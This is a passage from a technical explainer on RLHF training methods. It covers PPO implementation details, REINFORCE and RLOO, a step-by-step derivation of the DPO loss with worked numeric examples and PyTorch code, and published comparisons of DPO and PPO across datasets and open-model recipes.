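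The sources disagree most clearly about reward normalisation. PPO-max normalises the scores, and so does OpenRLHF, whose developers, Hu and colleagues, list it among the tricks that stabilise training. Ivison and colleagues did not normalise them. Their reward models had very different output ranges, but they found PPO "quite robust to such variation".

Advantage whitening probably explains why both approaches work. If a reward model's scores double and the value head's predictions double with them, the advantages double too, and whitening cancels the doubling. The balance between the scores and the KL penalty still changes, and Ivison and colleagues had to retune the penalty's coefficient. A coefficient of 0.05 suited their 13-billion-parameter reward models, and 0.0325 suited their 70-billion-parameter ones. They attributed this to the larger models being harder to exploit, but a difference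 in the scale of the scores could have contributed.

Training was much more sensitive to other settings. Going over each batch of answers more than once destabilised training for Ivison and colleagues, although Huang and colleagues made four updates per batch, as OpenAI had. Going through the whole set of prompts more than once sometimes made training collapse.

An attempt to save time caused the most trouble. Generating answers took more than 95% of training time, so the team raised the number of prompts per batch from 64 to 512 and still updated the model on 64 at a time. Like most PPO programs, theirs computed the token probabilities and value predictions for the whole batch in advance. By the last of the eight updates, those numbers came from an older version of the models. Training became severely unstable, and the value model could not learn fast enough to provide reliable advantages.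 Recomputing the numbers before each update fixed the instability. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, while the average benchmark score dropped from 61.7 to 61.1. The eight rows in the table don't cover this choice.

### Does a language model need PPO at all?

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the language-model company Cohere, questioned PPO itself, arguing that its safeguards solve a problem that RLHF hardly has. A program that learns a game from scratch starts with nearly random moves, so its estimates are noisy and one bad update can ruin it. A language model that has been through pretraining and SFT already gives most of the probability at each step to a few sensible tokens, so updates are less likely to be destructive.

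They first tested this on $\lambda$, the GAE setting that controls the balance between relying on actual rewards, which are noisy (at 1), and relying on the value head's predictions (at 0). On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ went from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, so the actual rewards worked better than the predictions despite their noise.

They then removed the clipping of the policy and value updates and found no meaningful difference. PPO's limit on the probability ratio had affected the loss less than 5% of the time. The limit also rarely applied in the log from OpenAI's 2019 program, and Zheng and colleagues found that changing it made little difference. Ivison and colleagues set the limit at the usual 0.2, but they updated once per batch, with dropout off. By their description of the program, every ratio is then 1 at the moment of the update, so the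 clip that distinguishes PPO from simpler policy-gradient methods could not have affected their PPO results.

Ahmadian and colleagues went on to drop the value model and treat a whole answer as a single action. The method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer by the same factor, the answer's reward minus a baseline. In a version called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the policy writes $k$ answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

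$$\hat A_i = R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(x,y_j),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. Suppose three summaries of the student's post about her flatmate earn 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The baseline for the best one is 0.3, so its advantage is 0.9. The other two get −0.15 and −0.75. No network has to learn to predict anything, and all the questions about how to initialise, clip and pretrain a value head disappear.

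With Llama and Pythia models, on dialogue and summarisation data, REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. This comparison is stronger evidence than the tests of $\lambda$ and clipping, which used only the training reward. But PPO has so many settings to get wrong that a gap of 20% could partly reflect a poorly tuned baseline, although being hard to tune is also a practical argument against PPO. RLOO has the drawback of needing several answers per prompt, and generation was already the slowest part of training. Hu and colleagues put it at 80% of the total training time for a 7-billion-parameter model.

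With REINFORCE, Ahmadian and colleagues still needed a good reward model, and they kept the KL penalty, which they called crucial.

Practice has since moved in their direction. GRPO also has no value head, and TRL supports it while keeping PPO in an experimental module. This reflects what engineers want to use, but it is not a controlled test of the claims about PPO.

### Requirements, substitutes and habits

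For some details, the formulas leave only one right answer. These include the sign of the KL penalty, the positions of left-padded tokens, the temperature at rescoring, dropout, and the order of computing returns and whitening advantages. Ablations of these are rare, perhaps because few people would pay to train a model with a known bug, so how much damage the wrong version does is mostly unknown.

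Experiments support two other requirements. PPO fails without an SFT model to start from, and with a learned reward model it also needs something to keep the policy near that starting point. It is less clear whether the EOS trick is required. Scores for unfinished answers are meaningless, but the trick is absent from four of the five columns in the comparison. In those four, answers may usually have finished in time, or unfinished ones may have been handled another way.

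Many of the stabilisers are substitutes for one another. Normalising scores, whitening rewards and whitening advantages all keep the size of the updates steady. One of them is probably enough, and advantage whitening is the most widely used. A learning-rate warm-up, pretraining the value model and freezing the policy for the first steps all protect the policy while the value model is still inaccurate. Zheng and colleagues recommend pretraining the value model instead of using a warm-up, while Hu and colleagues use both a warm-up and a policy freeze. A newcomer who adopts every recommended trick gets several solutions to the same problem, some of which may conflict.

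The other details look like habits, many of them inherited from work on games and robots. They include the 0.2 limit on the probability ratio, the clipped value loss, and a $\lambda$ of 0.95 instead of 1. The ratio limit is unnecessary only while updates are small, so a team that raises the learning rate or reuses each batch many times may need it again.

The remaining choices have no standard value. The right KL coefficient depends on the reward model, and the right moment to stop depends on what the team wants from the model. Ivison and colleagues followed one run through three passes over the prompts. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 judges the answers, kept rising to the end. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a minimum length, peaked halfway through the first pass. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at the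 end of that pass. A team that watched only AlpacaEval 2 would have trained past both peaks.

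## How does DPO reduce the PPO stage to a few lines of loss?

PPO searches for the policy that earns the highest reward after the KL penalty, and most of the know-how described so far exists to stop this search from going wrong. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford, May 2023) showed that engineers could skip this search. The paper starts from a formula for the policy that a perfect search would find, and uses it to turn the loss that trains a reward model into a loss that trains the policy itself.

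### The best policy as a formula

For a single prompt $x$, the RLHF objective is an average over every possible answer $y$, weighted by how likely the policy is to write it:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \Delta_\pi(y) \,\big].$$

Here $\Delta_\pi(y) = \log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the answer's log-ratio, the quantity that the KL penalty averages. The bracket is the answer's net reward, its score minus its share of the penalty. If one answer had a higher net reward than another, the policy could gain by moving a little probability towards it. That move would also raise the answer's penalty, so the advantage would shrink. The gains run out when every answer has the same net reward. Setting the bracket equal to a constant and solving for the policy gives

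$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model could write only two summaries of the student's post about her flatmate, the detailed one and the vague one. The reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.2, as before, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

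| Summary | Reference probability | Score | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Product | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.20 | 1.2 | 11.02 | 2.20 | 0.65 |
| Vague | 0.80 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.19 | 0.35 |

The products add up to $Z = 3.40$, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the last column. Both summaries then have a net reward of 0.61. A policy identical to the reference model would average 0.40, and so would one that always wrote the detailed summary, because the penalty would cancel its extra reward. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value OpenAI used for summaries, the best policy would write the vague summary about once in 120 million attempts.

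To prove that no other policy does better, Rafailov and colleagues rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$. With $\beta$ kept outside, it becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

Only the KL term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer.

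The proof assumes that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every answer some probability, which a language model does unless a filter such as top-k removes some tokens. It also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so it may only come close to $\pi^*$.

Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier uses of the formula going back to a 2007 paper on controlling robots. The formula alone doesn't produce a trained model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of up to 53 tokens, that is about $10^{249}$ sequences.

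### Why the normalising term drops out

Taking the logarithm of the formula and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \Delta_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

If we know the best policy, we can therefore calculate the reward it is best for. In the example, the detailed summary became 3.2 times as likely, which gives $0.5 \log 3.2$, or 0.59. Adding $0.5 \log 3.40$, or 0.61, recovers its score of 1.2. The same calculation for the vague summary gives −0.41 plus 0.61, or 0.2.

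The term that nobody can compute, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is the same for both summaries because it depends only on the prompt. The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so this term cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\, \Delta_{\pi^*}(y_w) - \beta\, \Delta_{\pi^*}(y_l).$$

For the two summaries this is 0.59 minus −0.41, or 1.0, which is also the difference between 1.2 and 0.2.

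This step assumes that annotators choose with the probabilities that the reward model's loss implies. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. The model can't describe people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but standard RLHF makes the same assumption when it trains a reward model.

The last step is to put the difference into the reward model's loss and to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the network in training, $\pi_\theta$, whose log-ratio is $\Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$:

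$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\, \Delta_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, \Delta_\theta(y_l) \big).$$

DPO training adjusts the policy until its own probabilities fit the annotators' choices. If the fit is perfect, the policy is the best one for the reward that those choices imply. The quantity $\beta\, \Delta_\theta(y)$ acts as the reward, which is why the paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

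Writing the reward in this form doesn't restrict which preferences it can express. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the scores of all answers to a prompt turns any reward function into a log-ratio without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy. DPO also avoids the problem Kutalev and Markoff described, that reward scores aren't comparable between prompts, because any offset shared by all answers to a prompt cancels. Rafailov and colleagues interpret OpenAI's practice of scoring human summaries at 0 as a rough, single-answer estimate of the same normalising term.

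DPO is equivalent to training a reward model in theory, but not exactly in a finite network. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the same preference pairs as their reward models, in the same order and with the same learning rate. At all three model sizes, the DPO models' implicit rewards ranked fewer validation pairs correctly than the reward models did. They suspected this was partly because a reward model can change a score a lot through its last layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. At their $\beta$ of 0.05, the log-ratios of two answers must differ by 20 to express a reward difference of 1. The reward model's loss also applies only at the EOS token, while DPO's applies to every token of the answer. They did not tune DPO separately, so its settings may explain part of the gap.

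### The loss in code

Rafailov and colleagues give the loss as a short PyTorch function. The version below does the same calculation, with the terms grouped as in the formula.

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

def dpo_loss(policy, reference, chosen, rejected, beta):
    # policy, reference: one log-probability per answer
    # chosen, rejected: where each pair's answers are in the batch
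    reward = beta * (policy - reference)
    margin = reward[chosen] - reward[rejected]
    loss = -F.logsigmoid(margin)
    return loss, reward.detach()
```

The function returns the rewards only for logging, and the call to `detach` keeps them out of the gradient.

In the example of the student's two summaries, $\beta$ is now 0.1. After some training, the chosen summary is 3 nats likelier than under the reference model, or about 20 times as likely (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). Each of its 30 tokens is only about 10% likelier on average. The rejected summary is 2 nats less likely, or about a seventh as likely as before.

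The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2, so the margin is 0.5. The policy's implied probability that an annotator picks the chosen summary is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.622, and the loss is $-\log 0.622$, or 0.474. When training began, the policy was an exact copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios were 0, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693 for every pair and any value of $\beta$.

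The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This weight was 0.050 at the start and is now 0.038. If the policy had moved the wrong way, to a margin of −0.5, it would be 0.062. Pairs that the policy gets wrong therefore count for more, and the weight shrinks as the policy gets them right. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without this weighting. On Reddit posts it produced summaries that began with a few relevant words and then repeated "when" dozens of times.

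An appendix to the paper derives the gradient from a loss in which the chosen and rejected answers are swapped. The resulting formula gives the largest push to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, 0.062 instead of 0.038 in the example. The main text has the right formula, and the mistake probably did little harm because PyTorch computes the gradient from the loss automatically. For the same reason, a newcomer to DPO doesn't need the gradient formula.

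The loss has no KL term, and the role of $\beta$ is less obvious than in PPO. If annotators would choose the detailed summary 73% of the time, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1, which takes a gap of 10 nats between the log-ratios at $\beta = 0.1$ and 2 nats at $\beta = 0.5$. So a larger $\beta$ still keeps the policy closer to the reference model. But a dataset usually has only one label for each pair, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens. How far the policy moves then also depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

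The paper's default settings are a $\beta$ of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs, and a learning rate of 1e-6, warmed up over 150 steps. For Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.5. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation still lists 0.1 and 1e-6 as defaults for TRL, but with a different optimiser and no warm-up. PyTorch's torchtune library based its DPO loss on TRL's. According to Lambert, SLiC-HF preceded DPO but did not catch on. Many other methods followed, and TRL now offers fifteen types of loss through a single setting.

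### What disappears, survives or moves into the data

The short loss function starts from one log-probability per answer, which the program must first compute correctly. Most of the PPO details that still apply to DPO concern this earlier step.

| What happens | Detail in a PPO run | In DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Separate reward model and the token where the program reads its score | The log-ratio between policy and reference model is the reward |
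| Disappears | Value head, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ | The loss compares whole answers, so there is no credit to divide between tokens |
| Disappears | Advantages and their whitening | The margin sets the size of the push |
| Disappears | Clipping of the policy and value updates | The loss uses neither an earlier policy nor a value prediction |
| Disappears | Normalising and whitening rewards | Constants cancel between two answers to one prompt |
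| Disappears | Adaptive KL coefficient | $\beta$ is a fixed number in the loss |
| Disappears | Sampling filters and rescoring at the sampling temperature | Training generates no answers |
| Survives | Masking the prompt | Needed for correct logs, and for any loss that averages over tokens |
| Survives | EOS token | Each answer must end with one, and the loss must include it |
| Survives | Padding | The log-probability must exclude it |
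| Survives | Dropout off | Otherwise the policy differs from the reference model at the start |
| Survives | Log-probabilities from the right reference model | They enter every loss |
| Moves into the data | Sampling temperature | Affects how varied the answers in the pairs are |
| Moves into the data | Length limit and penalty for unfinished answers | The lengths and endings of the answers in the pairs |
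| Moves into the data | Accuracy of the reward model | Accuracy of the labels |
| Moves into the data | Fresh answers from the current policy | Choice of the model that wrote the pairs |

Failing to mask the prompt doesn't change the DPO loss or its gradient, as long as the program sums log-probabilities over tokens. A language model reads from left to right, so the probabilities of the prompt's tokens don't depend on the answer that follows. Including them adds the same amount to both answers' log-probabilities, which cancels when the loss takes their difference. The logged rewards would be wrong, however, and the prompt would no longer cancel if the program averaged over tokens, because the two answers have different lengths.

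It is also easy to average by mistake, but the derivation needs the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. If the chosen summary has 30 tokens and the rejected one 16, averaging turns 3 nats and −2 nats into 0.1 and −0.125. The loss is then 0.682 instead of 0.474, which would make it look as though training had hardly started. TRL offers an averaged loss as a separate method, SimPO.

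A program that pads with the end-of-sequence (EOS) token can still drop the real EOS token from both answers, and Hugging Face's DPO trainer still pads with EOS by default when the tokenizer has no padding token.

Truncation can remove EOS from just one answer. TRL keeps the first 1,024 tokens of the prompt and answer together. If the prompt has 800 tokens, the chosen answer 300 and the rejected answer 200, the chosen answer loses its last 76 tokens and the rejected one stays whole. Only the rejected answer then keeps its EOS, which the loss makes less likely. OptimalScale's data processor instead cuts the prompt first, and the answers only if the text is still too long. According to a comment in PyTorch's torchtune code, the original DPO program did the same, but torchtune does not.

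Several of these errors show up before the first update, when every implicit reward should be 0 and the loss on every pair should be 0.693, apart from rounding. If they aren't, dropout may be on, or the reference log-probabilities may come from the wrong model or from text truncated at a different point. This check misses mistakes that affect both models equally, such as matching each prediction with the wrong token.

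The loss also doesn't show whether the reference model is a sensible choice. Rafailov and colleagues recommend the SFT model that wrote the answers in the pairs. They didn't have the model that produced Anthropic's dialogue data, so their reference there was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on the chosen answers. TRL defaults to the policy from the start of training, so someone who stops a run and later loads the half-trained policy as a new starting point would unintentionally change the reference model, and the loss would return to 0.693. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) describes the reference model as a confounding factor in DPO's results.

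DPO moves some choices into the data, where they are no easier to make, but someone else may already have made them. For example, OpenAI used a length limit to keep its PPO policy's summaries short. A DPO policy trained on the same comparisons has no such limit and learns how long its summaries should be from the pairs, which include much longer summaries.

The pairs also carry less information than a reward model's scores. As Lambert notes, DPO gives every pair equal weight, whether the chosen answer was much better than the rejected one or only slightly better. A reward model can score answers to prompts that no annotator has seen, but DPO can train only on prompts with labelled pairs. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, only PPO used additional unlabelled Reddit posts.

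### Two models, or one and a small file

DPO needs only two of PPO's four models, the policy and the frozen reference model. Because the preference pairs and the reference model never change, a program can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and remove the reference model from memory. For OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons, that is two numbers per pair, or about half a megabyte. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter reference model take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. PPO can't compute these values in advance because it generates new answers for every batch.

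Lambert says that storing the reference model's log-probabilities cuts peak memory in half. The saving is probably smaller when engineers train all of the policy's weights with Adam, because the policy then needs memory for its weights, their gradients and Adam's two running averages, while the frozen reference model needs memory only for its weights. At equal precision, the reference model would account for about a fifth of the total.

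Skipping generation saves more time. A policy needs 30 successive passes through the network to write a 30-token summary, but scoring a finished summary takes only one. Generation took up most of the PPO training time reported by Ivison and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues. DPO generates nothing during training, so a step resembles ordinary fine-tuning on two answers, plus a pass through the reference model for each answer unless its log-probabilities are already stored.

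According to the README for the reference code, *direct preference optimization*, training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data with four A100 processors took about an hour and a half for supervised fine-tuning and about two and three-quarter hours for DPO. The DPO stage therefore used about 11 GPU-hours. Hugging Face's attempt to run OpenAI's 2019 summarisation code used some 750 GPU-hours on a much smaller model, but the two aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed and the older processors were slower and mostly idle. *Zephyr*, a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with DPO on answers that another model had ranked, needed only a few hours of training.

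The README's example commands also turn off sampling during evaluation, since sampling can be very slow on several GPUs. A user who copies them gets the loss and the implicit rewards but no text, and has to generate samples separately to see whether the answers have improved.

A team that collects its own preference data still has to generate answers once, before training, and have someone compare them. Rafailov and colleagues expected that people would rather reuse public preference datasets, which would let many DPO users skip both steps.

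## Do models trained with DPO match those trained with PPO?

DPO and PPO aim in theory for the same policy, but one may still produce a better model. The first comparison favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each method's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, and it preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. They also tested a model that others had trained with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, and found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed an untuned 2.8-billion-parameter model. The poor result could mean that PPO is the weaker method, or only that this model was trained badly.

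### Why the same optimum can give different models

A policy that fits the annotators' choices perfectly is guaranteed to be the best one only if the pairs cover every answer it could write, and a real dataset usually compares two answers to a prompt. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, where a policy can reach the lowest possible DPO loss while giving most of its probability to an answer that no pair contains.

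To illustrate this with the student's post about her flatmate, suppose the reference model could also write a third summary, "My flatmate is a thief and I'm moving out", which is false. Annotators have compared only the detailed and vague summaries, and 73% choose the detailed one. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the loss is again lowest when the two log-ratios differ by 2 nats. Both policies in the table meet this condition.

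| Summary | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.200 | 0.611 | 0.068 |
| Vague | 0.700 | 0.289 | 0.032 |
| False | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.900 |

Policy B writes the false summary nine times out of ten, and its DPO loss is the same as policy A's. Under PPO's objective, the KL penalty is 0.90 for policy B and 0.21 for policy A. Policy B would be PPO's optimum only if the reward model scored the false summary at about 2.8, compared with 1.2 for the detailed one. That could happen, because no annotator labelled the false summary for the reward model either, and mistakes of this kind cause over-optimisation. But in PPO the false summary can raise the reward only if the policy generates it during training, so an engineer who reads the samples can catch the problem.

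A real policy starts as a copy of the reference model and uses the same weights for every answer, so it is unlikely to jump straight to policy B, but the DPO loss doesn't prevent it from drifting in that direction.

Training is also never perfect. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts PPO, which optimises the reward directly but from noisy estimates, with DPO, whose loss avoids that noise. However, no theorem guarantees that a lower DPO loss brings a higher expected reward.

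### Five datasets and eleven benchmarks

To compare the methods on equal terms, Ivison and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B and trained one model with DPO and one with PPO on each of five preference datasets. For PPO, they trained the reward model on the same pairs and took the prompts from the same dataset. They cut the datasets to 60,908 pairs each, except for Chatbot Arena, which had only 20,465. Nectar and UltraFeedback consist of answers that language models wrote and judged. The other three datasets come from votes on the StackExchange forums, votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, and Anthropic's crowdworkers.

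The table gives the average score over 11 benchmarks, followed by PPO's lead or deficit in four of the six categories.

| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Reasoning | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −1.0 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| Anthropic | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
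| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | +5.4 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +1.1 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| Mean difference | | +0.7 | +2.9 | +1.3 | +2.3 | −2.5 |

PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, and the difference is small but statistically significant at the 5% level. The methods were practically equal in factuality and instruction following, the two categories missing from the table.

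Coding is the only category in which PPO beat DPO on every dataset, and much of its lead there comes from DPO lowering the score. The SFT model scored 45.1 on coding. Averaged over the five datasets, DPO lowered this to 43.5 and PPO raised it to 46.4. PPO's lead in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers who vote there tend to prefer toxic answers. Training on those votes lowered the SFT model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. PPO's lead in reasoning comes largely from Nectar. Models trained with PPO were far more likely to work through a math problem step by step without being shown how, which may explain their higher reasoning scores.

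The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained with DPO on 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The best dataset raised instruction following and truthfulness by more than 8 points each over the SFT model. DPO scored 61.0 on UltraFeedback, while PPO scored at most 58.7 on the other four datasets it was tested on.

They repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They wrote that DPO did better, but their table shows PPO ahead, 64.9 to 64.1. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, which DPO has no direct way to use, raised PPO's score to 65.8. But PPO's results were less predictable than DPO's. When they also added mathematics and coding prompts, PPO's score fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3, although the same change had lowered the Llama 2 version's score by only 0.4 points.

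Getting PPO to work took the team a few weeks. Lambert, a co-author, wrote in *RLHF roundup*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that this "was definitely not easy". He also found the PPO models long-winded and "a little unhinged", despite their high scores on AlpacaEval.

### Did PPO win only because experts had tuned it?

In early 2024, DPO models held many of the best results on academic benchmarks, although ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with a reward model and PPO-like algorithms. Xu and colleagues suspected that academics weren't getting the best out of PPO, and they identified three settings that were key to its performance.

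Two of these are whitening the advantages and using large batches. The third is updating the reference model's weights as a slow running average of the policy's, so the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself instead of to the SFT model. With these settings, Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat the other methods on dialogue, safety and code. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% of the problems when it generated a thousand attempts at each and submitted ten. DeepMind's larger AlphaCode had solved 16.4%.

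They also ran PPO without the three settings. On dialogue, this baseline did better than DPO. On APPS, another set of programming problems, it did worse than both the SFT model it started from and a version of DPO that they repeated with fresh answers from the policy. PPO came out ahead on APPS only after tuning.

So for dialogue the answer is no, but for code the know-how decided the result. A competent team with an ordinary PPO program could have run the same experiment on APPS and found that repeated DPO was better. Some of the settings would have been easier for that team to find than others. Advantage whitening was already in every codebase that Ivison and colleagues compared. Large batches need more hardware, and neither Ivison and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues list the moving reference model.

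The coding results may overstate PPO's advantage on other tasks. Tests can check whether a program works, so the policy doesn't have to rely on a learned reward, which can be wrong. Ivison and colleagues cite this as a limitation of Xu and colleagues' comparison. Ivison and colleagues used learned reward models themselves.

### Fresh answers and fixed ones

PPO and DPO differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) isolated one difference, the source of the answers, by using the same loss for offline and online training. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between two log-ratios towards a fixed target. In offline training, the policy learned from a fixed set of answer pairs. In online training, the current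 policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and a preference model trained on the same fixed pairs picked the better one.

Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter model instead of human annotators to relabel every pair in four public datasets and later to judge the finished policies, which had 770 million parameters. They compared policies at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, because a policy that has moved further from it has had more chance both to improve and to over-optimise.

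Online training generally gave better answers than offline training at the same divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The gap was widest for Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data. If anything, the setup favoured offline training, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and run lengths for it but only one setting for online training.

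To find the cause, they saved every pair that an online run had produced, shuffled them, and trained offline on the result. Only the order of the data had changed, but the offline policy hardly improved, except on Chatbot Arena. A little shuffling did no harm. Next, they had the finished online policies write all the answers, in case the original ones had been too poor to learn from. The offline policy trained on these answers was only slightly better than the SFT model, although the policies that wrote them were much stronger. Taking at least one answer in each pair from the SFT model did help. Offline training seems to work best on answers that the policy might have written itself.

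The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues used T5 models, an older family from Google, and tested neither PPO nor DPO directly, though they expected the pattern to hold for other losses.

Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, asked why repeated rounds of DPO beat a single offline run, and credited the explicit preference model that labels the new answers. Tang and colleagues' experiment with shuffled data suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, because their preference model had labelled those pairs too. Zhang used DPO, not IPO, which may account for the difference. Zhang proposes an offline method that first trains a preference model, then trains the policy on that model's probabilities instead of on a plain choice between two answers.

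### Better at ranking, worse at writing

Huang and colleagues found that DPO's implied reward ranks pairs less accurately than a reward model does, which also seems to count against DPO. The result held across four random seeds. The held-out pairs were a demanding test because they compared 241 combinations of the models that had written the summaries, while the training pairs covered only 47.

Tang and colleagues found almost no connection between how well a policy ranks answers and how well it writes them, so poor ranking would not imply that DPO models write worse answers. Their offline policies picked the correct answer in 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs. The online policies did so in less than half, yet they wrote better answers. An online policy never trains on those pairs, and its own answers change throughout training, so it has no fixed set of answers to learn to rank.

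Huang and colleagues directly compare the text of the models' summaries for only one Reddit post. The SFT model's summary scored −3.4, the DPO model's 1.4, and the PPO model's 2.9. DPO achieved most of PPO's improvement over SFT here, but one post is very little evidence.

### What the developers of open models chose

Meta has tried both methods at scale. For *Llama 2* (2023), its engineers first used rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on it as in supervised fine-tuning. After the fourth version, they added PPO.

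A year later, Meta switched to DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using a reward model only for rejection sampling, to select data for supervised fine-tuning, and then training with DPO. Meta had also explored PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval. The paper reports this in one sentence, without figures, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much effort went into the PPO runs. Inexperience probably doesn't explain PPO's weaker results, since Meta had already used PPO for Llama 2.

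Meta's result seems to contradict that of Ivison and colleagues, whose Llama 3 model scored 56.0 on instruction following with PPO and 50.4 with DPO. But their instruction-following score combines IFEval with two versions of AlpacaEval, and in their longer PPO runs, IFEval scores fell while AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising. A team that cares most about IFEval could therefore reasonably prefer DPO.

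Meta's version of DPO was also not really offline, because each round trained mainly on the newest preference data, which Meta had collected with the best models from earlier rounds. The pairs were therefore close to what the policy would write. Tang and colleagues argue that an offline method with a constantly refreshed dataset is effectively an online one. The loss was still simple, but every round needed a new batch of human comparisons, which someone downloading a public dataset doesn't have.

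In June 2024, Ivison and several colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI found that PPO did better than DPO. The institute explored both methods again for *Tulu 3* (2024) that November and used DPO for the preference stage, on pairs that mixed answers from the Tülu 3 models with answers from other models. In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, Lambert, who also worked on Tülu 3, described "DPO vs. PPO" as a debate of the previous year. By then he divided post-training into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on specific tasks.

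*Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's later family of fully open models, follows this order. Its preference stage uses delta learning, in which a stronger and a weaker model write the two answers, so nobody has to compare the answers. Unlike in Meta's approach, the answers don't have to come from the model in training. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can detect what data a model was trained on, reran the sequence for the 7-billion-parameter version, with one pass of DPO on eight GPUs followed by 450 steps of GRPO. These recipes use DPO for preferences and GRPO for reinforcement learning, so neither stage needs PPO.

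### Closed laboratories

Outsiders know much less about companies that keep their training methods secret. OpenAI and Anthropic both described PPO training in 2022 papers, but apparently neither has published a comparison of PPO and DPO on its own models.

The remaining evidence is hearsay. In mid-2024, Lambert wrote that off-the-record conversations had led him to believe that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average". He wasn't told on which benchmarks, and he and Ivison and colleagues ran their comparison partly to check the claim. PPO led by 1.2 points on their best dataset. Lambert also reported that prominent friends in the field considered the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken.

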